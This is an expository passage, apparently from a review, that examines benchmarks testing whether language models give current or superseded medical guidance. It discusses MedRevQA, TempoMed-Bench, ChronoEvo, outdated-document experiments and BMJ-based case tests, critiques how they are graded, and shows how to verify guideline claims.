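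The rule still has one great advantage, which is that two graders can check the same sentence in the same document, whereas graders who each weigh the evidence for themselves may never agree. It works well for the narrow question of what a named body recommended on a given date. Graders need separate scores for whether the advice is well supported and whether it suits the patient.

### Naming the body, the date and the disagreement

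A chatbot cannot settle a dispute between authorities, but it can make its own answer easy to check. Suppose the mother of a six-week-old baby in Ohio asks whether he needs the rotavirus vaccine. A good reply might read:

> The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends it for all babies. You may see different federal advice because the CDC stopped recommending it for every child in January 2026, without its usual scientific review. A court halted that change in March, and the government appealed. I'm writing in December 2026, and the legal position could change. Babies need the first dose before they are 15 weeks old, so I'd ask his doctor about it soon.

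The reply names both bodies and gives dates, so the mother, her doctor or a grader can check each claim. It also avoids false balance by explaining how the disagreement arose. Saying only "Experts disagree about this vaccine" would be true of the authorities, but it could leave her thinking that new research had cast doubt on the vaccine.

Most answers need much less detail. When the main authorities agree, an answer only needs to name one of them and give the date of its guidance. Adding a paragraph about possible disputes would make settled advice look doubtful.

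## Tests of what models remember: current or superseded guidance

A model's training text often contains both the old and new versions of a recommendation. Researchers test which version a model gives from memory by asking it about advice that has changed, without giving it any reference text.

### Reviews that changed their verdict

Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, updates many of them as new trials appear. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) used these updates to build a test. They collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the objective in each abstract as a question and label the conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions.

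Most of the questions come from reviews that Cochrane had never updated. The other 4,379 reviews form 1,535 groups, each with two to nine versions of a review on the same question. The verdict changed in 512 of these groups, most often from "not enough information" to a definite answer. A second dataset, MedChangeQA, contains those 512 questions, with the latest verdict and the most recent earlier verdict that differed from it.

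One question is whether probiotics reduce the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in very premature or very small babies.

| Review | What the reviewers concluded | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Probiotics prevent severe disease and deaths, and practice should change | Supported |
| 2023 | The evidence is of low to moderate certainty, and large, high-quality trials are still needed | Not enough information |

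Mistral 24B, an open model, answered "supported" and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. It was clearly repeating the older review, but the new label is debatable because the researchers had instructed GPT-4o-mini to choose "not enough information" only when a review lacked evidence, not when the certainty was low, and the 2023 reviewers did have evidence. None of the three labels fits a careful answer, which would report the earlier favourable finding and add that the latest reviewers thought the evidence too weak to guide practice.

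### Outdated, or only guessing?

Vladika and colleagues put the questions to eight models. On the 512 questions whose verdicts had changed, the models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time, and the researchers concluded that all eight rely on outdated knowledge.

For comparison, a model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would give the outdated one 33% of the time. A model that always answered "not enough information" would give it 46% of the time, because that was the old verdict on 237 of the 512 questions.

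The last two columns of the table show recall averaged across the three verdicts. Recall for "supported", for example, is the share of "supported" questions that a model answered with "supported". Random guessing or giving the same verdict every time scores about 33.3%.

| Model | Gave the outdated verdict | Recall against old verdicts | Recall against latest verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
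| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 38.6% | 35.1% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 37.6% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 36.6% | 39.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 35.3% | 35.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 37.1% | 30.8% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 39.8% | 34.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 37.2% | 35.5% |

No model did much better than guessing against either set of verdicts. If the models had firmly memorised the old verdicts, they should have scored well against them. Six models did slightly better on the old verdicts, but Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 did better on the new ones, and with only 512 questions most of these gaps could be due to chance. The scores suggest that the models had mostly not learned the reviews' conclusions in either version, though their answers may lean slightly towards the older one.

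Vladika and colleagues acknowledge that a model may choose the old label because it misread the question or reasoned badly. Their better evidence comes from reading the models' explanations, which often cited reviews that were many years old. But even in this analysis, they sometimes call an answer outdated when it is wrong but not outdated. One question was whether people with sickle cell disease in malarial areas should routinely take drugs to prevent malaria. Cochrane's verdict was "not enough information" in 2006 and "supported" in 2019. Llama 3.3 answered "refuted", which matches neither verdict.

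Extra medical training did not help much. PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral had further training on biomedical papers, including the abstracts of Cochrane reviews, yet both scored close to 35% against the latest verdicts. Evidently, a model can be trained on a review and still be unable to give its conclusion.

The explanations also differed in how much they would help a grader. Cochrane appeared in 2,344 of PMC-LLaMA's 16,501 answers but in only two of GPT-4o's, which tended to use general phrases such as "studies have shown". A grader who sees "a Cochrane review from 2014" knows how old the evidence is and can look for a newer version, but "studies have shown" gives no date to check.

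The full set of 16,501 questions provides stronger evidence that models know older medicine better. The average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Vladika and colleagues put every model's training cutoff in 2023, so the cutoff cannot explain a decline that began years before.

### Guideline versions as exam questions

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built a test called TempoMed-Bench from clinical guidelines instead of reviews. They used language models for most of the work:

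1. They searched PubMed Central, a free archive of more than 7.5 million papers, for articles labelled as guidelines or with "guideline" in the title, and found 23,195.
2. A language model checked whether a professional society had issued each one, then looked for earlier versions by the same organisation on the same topic. After some corrections, this gave 3,411 sequences of guidelines.
3. Where the full texts were available, a model compared the current version with each older one and extracted recommendations that had changed. Another model checked that both recommendations concerned the same disease, the same patients and the same decision. This left 721 pairs.
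4. A model turned each pair into a multiple-choice question about an invented patient, naming the guideline and its year. One option matches the current guideline, one matches the old guideline, two are plausible but wrong, and the last is "I don't know".

The researchers also asked each question in two altered forms, for example with the options reordered, because some models favour certain positions.

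In one question, a 45-year-old Korean woman with high blood sugar, a fatty liver and a waist of 87 cm asks whether she is obese. Her body mass index (BMI) is 24.2, just below the Korean threshold of 25. According to the answer key, she was not obese under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, which used BMI alone, but is obese under its 2024 guideline, which also considers body fat and its effects on health. The key may be wrong about 2024, because under that guideline doctors confirm excess fat "in addition to BMI", which could mean that a patient must still reach the BMI threshold. But the next step, checking for organ damage and other effects, applies "regardless of BMI", which fits the key better.

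| Model | Current | Outdated | Other wrong option | "I don't know" | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.3% | 15.9% | 6.2% | 31.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 0.1% |
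| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 15.6% | 3.6% | 0.1% |

GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. It chose the outdated option about five times as often as the two other wrong options combined, which is better evidence of outdated memory than anything in MedChangeQA. But part of the difference may arise because a committee of specialists once endorsed the outdated option, whereas a language model made up the other two. The outdated option is therefore probably the most plausible wrong answer, even for a model that was never trained on the old guideline.

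The models differed most in how often they chose "I don't know". GPT-4.1 never did, while GPT-4o did so on 37% of questions. The rate does not follow model size or family in any simple way, since Qwen2.5-14B abstained on nearly a third of the questions and the smaller Qwen2.5 model on almost none.

GPT-4o abstained on more than a third of the questions, which lowered its share of outdated answers to 8%, about half that of GPT-5. However, it does not seem to have abstained mainly where it would have been wrong. When it did choose a medical option, it chose the current one 83% of the time, only slightly more often than GPT-4.1 (78%), which attempted every question.

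Ranking by accuracy alone would put GPT-4o below Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model that gave outdated advice on 27% of the questions. Which model is better for a patient depends on how much harm an outdated answer would do compared with no answer. For someone choosing a cancer treatment, an outdated answer could do far more harm than no answer.

### Newer guidance, older guidance and the training cutoff

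Guan and colleagues grouped the questions by the year of the current guideline and found that accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at each model's training cutoff. The cutoff is therefore a poor guide to how accurately a model will answer questions about a given guideline. A model with a cutoff in late 2023 may answer accurately about a 2015 guideline but inconsistently about one from early 2023.

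*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a smaller study presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, found the opposite pattern. It used 363 automatically generated questions about advice that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 guideline. Accuracy rose sharply only in models whose training data presumably extended past the later version. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B scored above 90%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B scored much lower.

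The workshop study attributes the jump to the training dates, but the models with later dates were also more capable. GPT-5 would probably beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical questions whose answers had not changed for decades. A fairer test would also include such questions and check whether the gap between the two models was larger for the changed advice.

Both patterns can also be real. The COVID-19 guideline was among the most discussed medical documents of its time, so the training data of a model trained soon after its publication would have repeated its advice many times. Most guidelines in TempoMed-Bench attracted far less attention, and text about them accumulated over years. An average over hundreds of such guidelines would fall gradually even if the result for each one changed fairly suddenly, at its own time.

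The models were much worse at recalling what guidelines used to recommend. Guan and colleagues changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the previously outdated option correct. For the Korean patient, "2024" became "2022", and the right answer became that she was not obese. The models' accuracy on these historical questions was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidance. A chatbot with this weakness could not reliably tell the man who started a beta-blocker in 2010 whether his doctor had followed the standards of the time.

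Guan and colleagues suggest that models may forget old guidance during training. The models may also choose the treatment that looks best by modern standards, regardless of the year.

The researchers also took guidelines with exactly two versions and asked the model, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether it agreed with the old recommendation and whether it agreed with the new one. The correct response was to accept the old recommendation until the update and the new one afterwards. GPT-5 switched at roughly the right year for only about 4% of the guidelines, and its answers on 78% followed no recognisable pattern.

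The scoring behind the 78% figure is probably too strict. To match the expected pattern, a model must accept the old recommendation in every year before the update. But the earliest of the older guidelines in the benchmark dates from 2001, so none of them existed in 2000. A model that correctly rejected a recommendation for that year would therefore not match the pattern.

These results and the finding that models are more accurate on older medicine can both be true, because they rest on different comparisons. Accuracy by year compares different topics, and a model may be more accurate on a 2012 asthma guideline than on a 2024 lung cancer guideline. The historical questions compare two versions of the same guideline, and there the models favoured the newer one.

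Guan and colleagues also let GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 use two systems for searching the medical literature, ToolUniverse and Biomni. The largest drop in accuracy was 3.15 percentage points, for GPT-5 with Biomni on current guidance. The largest gain was 14.14 points, for GPT-5 with ToolUniverse on historical guidance, where its accuracy had been only 38%. On current guidance, the largest gain was 5.6 points. In one failure the researchers examined, the model had found the right guideline but had also collected other documents that may have conflicted with it.

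Before searching, GPT-5 was 79.7% accurate on current guidance in this comparison, up from 71% in the main results. The researchers probably left out its invalid and "I don't know" answers here, since removing them from the main results gives almost exactly 79.7%.

### Advice that was never in force

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, invented outdated advice instead of looking for real changes in guidance. They took 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes and wrote a contradictory version of each, which might change "adults under 60" to "adults under 70" or replace one class of drug with another. Qwen2.5-72B then wrote eleven patient scenarios for each current and each contradictory recommendation, ten of them with an added social or psychological factor, such as a patient who had already diagnosed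 himself. In the resulting test, ConflictMedQA, a model has to endorse or reject the advice in each of 4,290 scenarios.

GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the invented ones. It must therefore have endorsed both of the contradictory versions in at least half of the pairs. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed more of both kinds, accepting 92% of the current recommendations and rejecting only 28% of the invented ones. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the invented recommendations, but GPT-4o had the highest average of the two rates, at 65%, compared with 50% for a model that endorsed everything.

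This is a serious weakness, but it is not evidence of outdated memory. No guideline ever contained the invented recommendations, so GPT-4o cannot have memorised them from one. It may have missed a small change in an age limit, or it may tend to agree with whatever a scenario proposes. In the published abstract, Wu and colleagues write that models struggle to reject "incorrect" recommendations, which is more careful wording than the "outdated" they used in an earlier version of the paper.

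An advantage of the invented advice is that the researchers could control exactly what changed. A real revision often changes the patients covered, the dose and the strength of the recommendation at once, which makes it hard to tell which change a model missed.

### Why older text may dominate

Most companies keep their training data secret, but the developers of OLMo 2 publish theirs, a collection of about 3 trillion tokens called Dolma. Vladika and colleagues searched it for the name of Cochrane's journal and found 144,493 matches. They then counted how often the title of each review in MedRevQA appears. The average and median counts both fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. Other papers, news sites and blogs have had more time to cite the older reviews. Earlier research suggests that models memorise text better the more often it appears in their training data.

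This is a plausible reason for the lower scores on recent reviews. It explains less well why a model would prefer the old version of a review to its update. Cochrane usually keeps the same title when it revises a review, so a count of titles often cannot distinguish the two versions. OLMo 2 also fits the theory poorly. The evidence that older reviews are more common comes from its training data, yet it gave the smallest share of outdated verdicts and did slightly better on newer reviews.

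*Dated Data* (2024) offers another explanation. It finds that the cutoff a company reports often differs greatly from the effective cutoff, the date that best matches the version of a source the model knows. One cause is that large collections of web pages contain many older copies. A page about beta-blockers written in 2015 can turn up unchanged in a collection from 2023. Another is that developers miss some duplicates when they try to remove them, so several old versions of a document may remain alongside the latest one.

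A model may also have learned the new fact and still give the old one by default. *ViAdminShift* (2026) shows this outside medicine, with questions about the 2025 reform that merged many of Vietnam's administrative units. When the question gave no date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time for units that the reform had absorbed. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, did so 6% to 70% of the time, and less often when the system prompt included a date after the reform. According to *ViAdminShift*, a test that doesn't mention the reform would make this default look like ignorance, while one that names it would make most models look up to date.

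The same problem probably affects the medical tests. MedRevQA uses plain questions, so a model may answer wrongly even when it has knowledge that a better prompt would bring out. The questions in TempoMed-Bench include the guideline's name and year, which few patients would mention, so GPT-5's 71% may overstate how often a patient who only describes her illness would get current advice.

### Machine-written questions and ageing models

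Language models wrote many of the questions and labels in these tests, and their mistakes affect the scores. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked 100 items from MedRevQA and judged 95% of the questions and 92% of the labels correct. At that rate, about 1,300 of the 16,501 labels would be wrong. The annotators checked and corrected all 512 labels in MedChangeQA, so those labels are more reliable.

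TempoMed-Bench relies on language models at nearly every step, including the check on whether a recommendation had changed. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, reused its sequences of guidelines to test models that were given the new guidance to read. They first rechecked the links between guidelines, because a later guideline in a sequence is not always a direct revision of the earlier one.

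Some questions may also give away their answers. One asks how a radiotherapy department should replace its paper checklists. The correct option is by far the longest and mentions risk analysis and regular updates, while one of the wrong options proposes removing human checks. A model could choose correctly without having seen the guideline. Llama-3.2-3B's score of 54% also suggests that some questions can be answered this way, since guessing among the four medical options would give 25% and a model that small is unlikely to remember hundreds of revisions by professional societies.

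The models that studies test are also getting older. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) examined 5,775 publications and found that the newest model in each was on average about four months old in early 2023 but 18 months old by the second quarter of 2026. GPT-5, which scored 71%, is the strongest of the models in this section that had to answer medical questions from memory. Newer models have more recent training data and may do considerably better.

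The same questions would not always test newer models fairly. None of MedRevQA's verdicts is more recent than January 2024, so a model that has learned of a 2025 update could have a correct answer marked wrong. TempoMed-Bench largely avoids this problem because each question names a year, and what the Korean society recommended in 2024 will stay the same even if it later revises its guideline.

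## Tests of whether models use updated guidance they are given

Retrieval can make up for a model's outdated knowledge only if the model gets the right document and applies it properly. The simplest test skips the search and gives the model the right document.

### Noticing a change and applying all of it

Zeng and colleagues built such a test, called ChronoEvo, from the full texts of 379 pairs of older and newer guideline versions. GPT-5 extracted 1,849 apparent changes in individual recommendations, then checked each one against both texts, which left 1,709. The researchers sorted these into 12 types, such as a new recommendation, a different dose or a change in recommendation strength.

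For each change, a model received the topic, the old recommendation, and evidence from the new guideline, with the year of each guideline. Its task was to update the recommendation, so it did not have to search or work out which guideline was newer. GPT-5 then judged whether the answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included every clinically important part of the change.

An invented example shows how these judgments can differ. Suppose that under an old guideline, doctors should keep every heart attack patient on a beta-blocker for life. Under the new version, they may consider stopping the drug after a year in patients with an ejection fraction of 50% or more, and should then check heart rate and blood pressure.

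| Answer | Recognises the change | Clinically correct | Includes the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Continue the beta-blocker for life." | No | No | No |
| "Stop the beta-blocker after a year." | Yes | No | No |
| "At 50% or more, consider stopping after a year." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "At 50% or more, consider stopping after a year, then check heart rate and blood pressure." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

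The second answer drops the condition and turns an option into an order. The third omits only the follow-up check.

All 14 models in the study recognised changes much more often than they applied them in full. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
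| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, gave clinically incorrect advice about one time in twelve when its prompt included the new evidence. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, but the gap between recognising a change and applying all of it hardly narrowed with model size.

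Part of this gap probably arises because the prompt asked for a direct and concise answer, while the strictest measure required every important detail. For Qwen3-4B, the small open model that Zeng and colleagues analysed most closely, the odds of including the whole change roughly halved with each standard deviation of extra length in the new recommendation.

To check GPT-5's judgments, the researchers had an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon independently assess 300 answers and then settle their disagreements. The surgeons found that 92.3% of the answers recognised the change, 79.3% were clinically correct and 52.0% included the whole change. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically wrong and the other 83 were still clinically correct. The researchers oversampled certain types of case, especially replacements of one recommendation by another, so these percentages describe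 only the 300 answers.

The surgeons had the new evidence and the reference answer, so they did not need to remember guidelines from other specialties. GPT-5 was slightly more lenient than the surgeons, judging 57.3% of the same answers complete. It had also extracted and verified the changes, so any mistakes it made then could carry over into its grading.

### Why old advice survives in a new answer

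Most incomplete answers left something out, and only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept superseded advice. That rate was 10.7% when the guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, 10.6% when it had extended the advice to more patients, and 3.0% when it had added a recommendation.

After Zeng and colleagues adjusted for the length and similarity of the texts and the years between them, the odds of keeping old advice were 4.4 times as high for changes in strength or certainty as for additions (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 10.5). The interval is wide because only about 16 answers of each type kept old advice. Changes in strength or certainty had the highest rate, but the difference between them and extensions to more patients is too small to be meaningful.

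The study did not establish why this happens. One plausible explanation is that an addition gives the model little old advice to repeat. A change in strength may alter only one word, such as "should" to "may", and leave the drug, dose and patients the same, so a model that repeats the old sentence gets only that word wrong.

Such an answer also overstates certainty. It names the right drug but recommends it as firmly as the old guideline did, even though the committee has since become less sure. A grader who checks only the choice of drug would miss this error.

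A stronger prompt that told Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence ahead of the old recommendation reduced the share of answers with superseded advice from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. It did not measurably increase the share of answers that included the whole change.

### When the supplied document is out of date

A search can also return the old guideline without the new one. Ahmed and colleagues tested this case with 317 reversals of official advice or rules, 87 of them medical and the rest from law, software and online platform policies. The researchers first asked the model each question without any document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with one outdated document, a single line that gave a year and the approach recommended at the time. They counted how many of the correct answers the document overturned.

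GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly without help, but changed 74 of those answers (89%) to match the outdated document when given it. The paper does not separately label the prompt used in this run, but it appears to be the strongest of several. That prompt described the outdated document as the "most current" documentation and told the model to follow it over its prior knowledge. The 89% therefore measures the model's tendency to follow instructions at least as much as its judgment.

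The researchers tested two smaller models, varying the label and the instruction separately. The table shows the share of correct medical answers that the outdated document overturned.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Document with its year | 37% | 30% |
| Document labelled "most current" | 61% | 34% |
| Document with its year, plus an instruction to follow it | 75% | 66% |
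| Document labelled "most current", plus the instruction | 76% | 66% |

The instruction roughly doubled the share of correct answers that changed, but about a third changed even without it. The rate for GPT-5.5 under a neutral prompt could be far below 89%. However, a hospital that wants a chatbot to follow its own guidelines might well give it a similar instruction, and one forgotten document among them could then do a lot of harm.

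When given matching up-to-date documents and the same instruction, six open models each gave the current answer to 86 or 87 of the 87 medical questions. These results are much better than ChronoEvo's, probably because each document stated the new recommendation in one line and the judge only had to decide whether the answer matched the new advice or the old.

### Publication dates and end dates

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models notice from the dates that a document is old. They took 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the earlier advice stopped applying. They gave each model the same old evidence twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the advice was in force the first time and superseded the second. The right response was to switch from the old answer to the new one.

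When dates were the only cue, Qwen2.5-72B switched in 6 of the 50 reversals and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. Adding a sentence to the prompt about when the evidence stopped applying raised these counts to 50 and 47. With the same information in a small table, both models switched in all 50. Smaller models from the same families improved much less.

The poor result with dates alone is partly understandable. An old document may still be in force, so a model that has never learned of a replacement cannot infer one from two dates.

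An explicit end date solves this problem, but someone has to record it, and gaps in such records can do harm. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), automated judges caught markedly fewer replaced documents when they had a register that omitted the replacement than when they had only the texts.

A model may also follow a document that it would label outdated. When Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to label the 87 outdated medical recommendations, it labeled all of them superseded. But when they instructed it in a separate prompt to follow the document, it gave the superseded advice on 32 of 53 questions that it could answer correctly without help. Its labels were not very reliable, though, since it also labeled 39 of the 87 current recommendations superseded.

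Another approach is to keep old documents from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues ranked search results by a score that weighted relevance and recency equally and gave a small bonus to text that mentioned a replacement. The library held one current and two outdated documents for each question. When the dates were accurate, the ranking reduced the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned, with reductions of 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. For GPT-4o on medical questions, the share overturned fell from 62% to 53%. The ranking had little or no benefit without dates, and it never put the current document first when the dates were wrong.

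### From a reference work to patient cases

The documents in these tests are short and on the right topic, but a doctor usually has to find the part of a long text that fits the patient. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this with BMJ Best Practice, a point-of-care reference. All but one of the researchers work at Google, and they tested only its Gemini models.

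They used language models to turn the reference work into a test:

1. Gemini 3 Flash read 436 articles and extracted the possible diagnoses, tests and complications for each condition. It also turned the treatment advice into a tree whose branches depend on details such as severity, other illnesses and whether an earlier drug had failed.
2. Fixed rules and further model checks compared each extract with the article, and the model corrected the errors they found.
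3. From each item or path through a tree, the model wrote patient cases, each with a reference diagnosis and plan that served as the grading criteria.
4. More checks looked for cases that gave away the answer or did not fit the intended branch, and the model rewrote them.

This produced 32,621 cases based on the US articles, and the researchers sampled 3,200 for their main test.

A separate test covers recent changes, identified by comparing BMJ's December 2025 and September 2026 editions. Of 283 revised US topics, 140 contained a change that would lead a doctor to act differently. Those 140 topics gave 630 cases in which the old and new advice lead to different plans.

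One case describes a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. The old advice was to start drug treatment at a risk of 10%, so he would have needed only lifestyle changes. The new threshold is 7.5%, so he should now take a drug as well. The grading criteria list the new action and the outdated one that the plan should avoid.

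An automated judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each plan as adherent or as a minor, moderate or major deviation. Adherence is the share of plans rated adherent.

### Web search, the new text and the old text

The table shows average adherence across seven Gemini models on the 630 cases about recent changes.

| What the model received | Adherence |
|---|---|
| The patient case only | 70.9% |
| The case and web search results | 75.5% |
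| The case and the updated article | 85.9% |
| The case and the superseded article | Well below 70.9% |

A model could have learned the new blood pressure threshold before BMJ revised its article, because the threshold comes from a 2025 American guideline. A model might also choose the right plan for other reasons, so the 70.9% does not measure the share of changes that the models had learned.

Web search raised adherence by 4.6 points, compared with 15.0 points for the updated article. Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that the search sometimes missed a recent revision or returned older sources. It ran only one round of queries and used the top two results for each, so a system that kept searching might do better. But more elaborate search tools had uneven results in the test by Guan and colleagues.

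The superseded article reduced adherence for every model. The prompt described the article as relevant but did not tell the model to trust it over its own knowledge. This result, obtained with full articles and realistic patients, supports the finding that outdated documents can mislead models even without an instruction to follow them.

About one plan in seven still did not follow the guidance when the model had the updated article. One reason is that a full article covers many kinds of patient. In the main test, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 83.1% adherence unaided, 92.4% with the full article and 96.2% with only the relevant section. For example, in a case of suspected late Lyme disease, the guidance limits a confirmatory test to one type of antibody once symptoms have lasted more than four weeks. The model followed this rule with only the relevant section, but ordered tests for two types of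 antibody with the full article.

### The same patient in another country

The researchers also compared the US and international editions and wrote 731 pairs of cases in which the advice differs. One concerns a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. The US edition recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for almost everyone her age with diabetes, so she would start one. The international edition follows British guidance, which offers statins routinely only at a risk of 10% or more, so she would not.

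Without help, the models scored 11.1 points higher for adherence on the US versions. Some answers to international cases used local details, such as the British emergency number 999, but still applied American thresholds. A grader could easily assume from these details that the advice was local too.

Web search raised adherence by 4.2 points on the international cases and made almost no difference on the US ones. Giving the models the right edition of the guidance narrowed the gap to 5.4 points, but they still followed it more reliably on the US cases (82.4%) than on the international ones (77.0%).

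### When a hedge counts as an error

Models could also lose marks for caution. In the main test, a plan that mentioned the right test or treatment could still fail if it put a condition on an action that was needed immediately, for example by advising it only "if symptoms persist or worsen". For one patient, who had back pain with measurable weakness in the foot, the guidance calls for an immediate MRI scan. When given the full article, Gemini 3.8 Flash usually postponed the scan or advised against it, because it applied a rule for uncomplicated back pain.

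Errors of this kind, together with the error of treating an urgent case as routine, appeared in 1.0% of the model's plans when it had the relevant section and 1.6% when it had the full article. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the errors and no clinician checked them. The judge's instructions allowed a plan to postpone a non-urgent test if it clearly stated what should trigger the test.

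This is a reasonable way to grade answers about the patient with the weak foot, because a delay could harm him and the guidance is clear. It would be less fair for an unsettled question like the one about beta-blockers, where a conditional plan may describe the evidence accurately. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that BMJ Best Practice is a single editorial source and may differ from other guidelines.

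### How far to trust the judge

All these adherence figures depend on the automated judge. Bergamaschi and colleagues report that its rating exactly matched a physician's on 178 of 200 AI-written plans (89.0%). However, they had tuned the judge's instructions on the same 200 cases, so the figure probably overstates how well it would agree with physicians on new ones. The physicians' ratings were also not fully independent, because they were shown the rating from an earlier version of the judge and confirmed or corrected it.

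The sample also made agreement easier, because the physicians rated 158 of the 200 plans adherent. A judge that always chose "adherent" would have agreed with them 79% of the time. The actual judge rated as adherent 13 of the 42 plans in which the physicians found a deviation. It detected the only major deviation, but one case is very weak evidence that it would detect dangerous advice. The researchers did not validate the judge on the cases about recent changes or regional differences, where it received an extra checklist.

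Other checks were more reassuring, though they measured the judge's consistency rather than its accuracy. The judge gave the same rating 98.5% of the time when it graded the same plans again, and 96.0% of the time when the researchers padded the plans to more than twice their length without changing the medical content.

### Physicians on the same cases

Nine primary care physicians also wrote plans for the 200 cases, one physician per case. They could use their usual reference works but not AI. The judge rated 50.5% of their plans adherent. The physicians could then revise each plan after reading one from Gemini 3 Flash, which had used web search and combined four drafts. Adherence rose to 70.0%.

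The 50.5% is not a fair measure of how well these physicians practise, because more than half of the cases needed hospital or specialist care, outside the usual work of a primary care clinic. Adherence was about 61% on ordinary clinic cases and 30% on specialist ones. Most of the shortfall came from omissions, and only 2.0% of the plans had a major deviation.

The grading also favours long answers, because adding tests and referrals to a plan could improve its rating, although padding it with words did not. Physicians tend to write short notes and spread tests over several visits, whereas a model can easily list every test in the textbook. Bergamaschi and colleagues state that the study does not show whether AI outperforms primary care physicians.

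The improvement to 70.0% is also hard to interpret. No comparison group revised its plans without AI, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look. The researchers had validated the judge only on AI-written plans, so its accuracy on the physicians' shorter notes is unknown.

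## Checking claims against sources that change

In most of these tests, graders compare an answer with a reference that someone else prepared. A grader who has no reference, or doubts the one provided, can only check whether a claim is current by tracing it to its source. This takes six steps, and each can go wrong.

### Verifying one sentence about beta-blockers

The conditional answer to the heart attack patient included the claim that American guidelines from 2025 "still advise starting the drug in hospital and leave open how long to continue". A grader might check the first half of that claim in December 2026 as follows.

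| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Isolate the claim | US guidelines advise starting a beta-blocker in hospital after a heart attack |
| Find the responsible body | The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, with three other societies |
| Find the version in force | The 2025 guideline, published online on 27 February 2025 |
| Look for amendments and retractions | A correction dated 11 November 2025, which the grader has to read |
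| Match the population and place | A patient in the US with any ejection fraction and no contraindication |
| Record the check | The date, the link and the exact sentence in the guideline |

Isolating the claim is hard because a summary can merge two claims into one. The American College of Cardiology's *To β or Not to β?* (2026) describes beta-blockers in the Norwegian and Danish trial as associated with "reduced mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events". The trial counted deaths together with other events, and deaths alone barely differed between the groups. A grader who relied on this summary would approve a false claim that the drug had saved lives.

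Research papers can be just as unreliable about what guidelines recommend. *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes* (2026), an analysis of the REBOOT trial, opens by saying that current guidelines recommend beta-blockers after a heart attack regardless of ejection fraction. That is true of the American guideline, but the 2023 European one only advises doctors to consider the drug when ejection fraction is above 40%. The grader therefore needs to read the guideline itself, and sometimes more than one. The American Heart Association's page for the 2025 guideline also lists a 2023 guideline on chronic coronary disease, which covers the same patient later on. A grader who opened only the 2025 document would miss the 2023 guideline's advice that doctors may reassess the need for a beta-blocker after a year.

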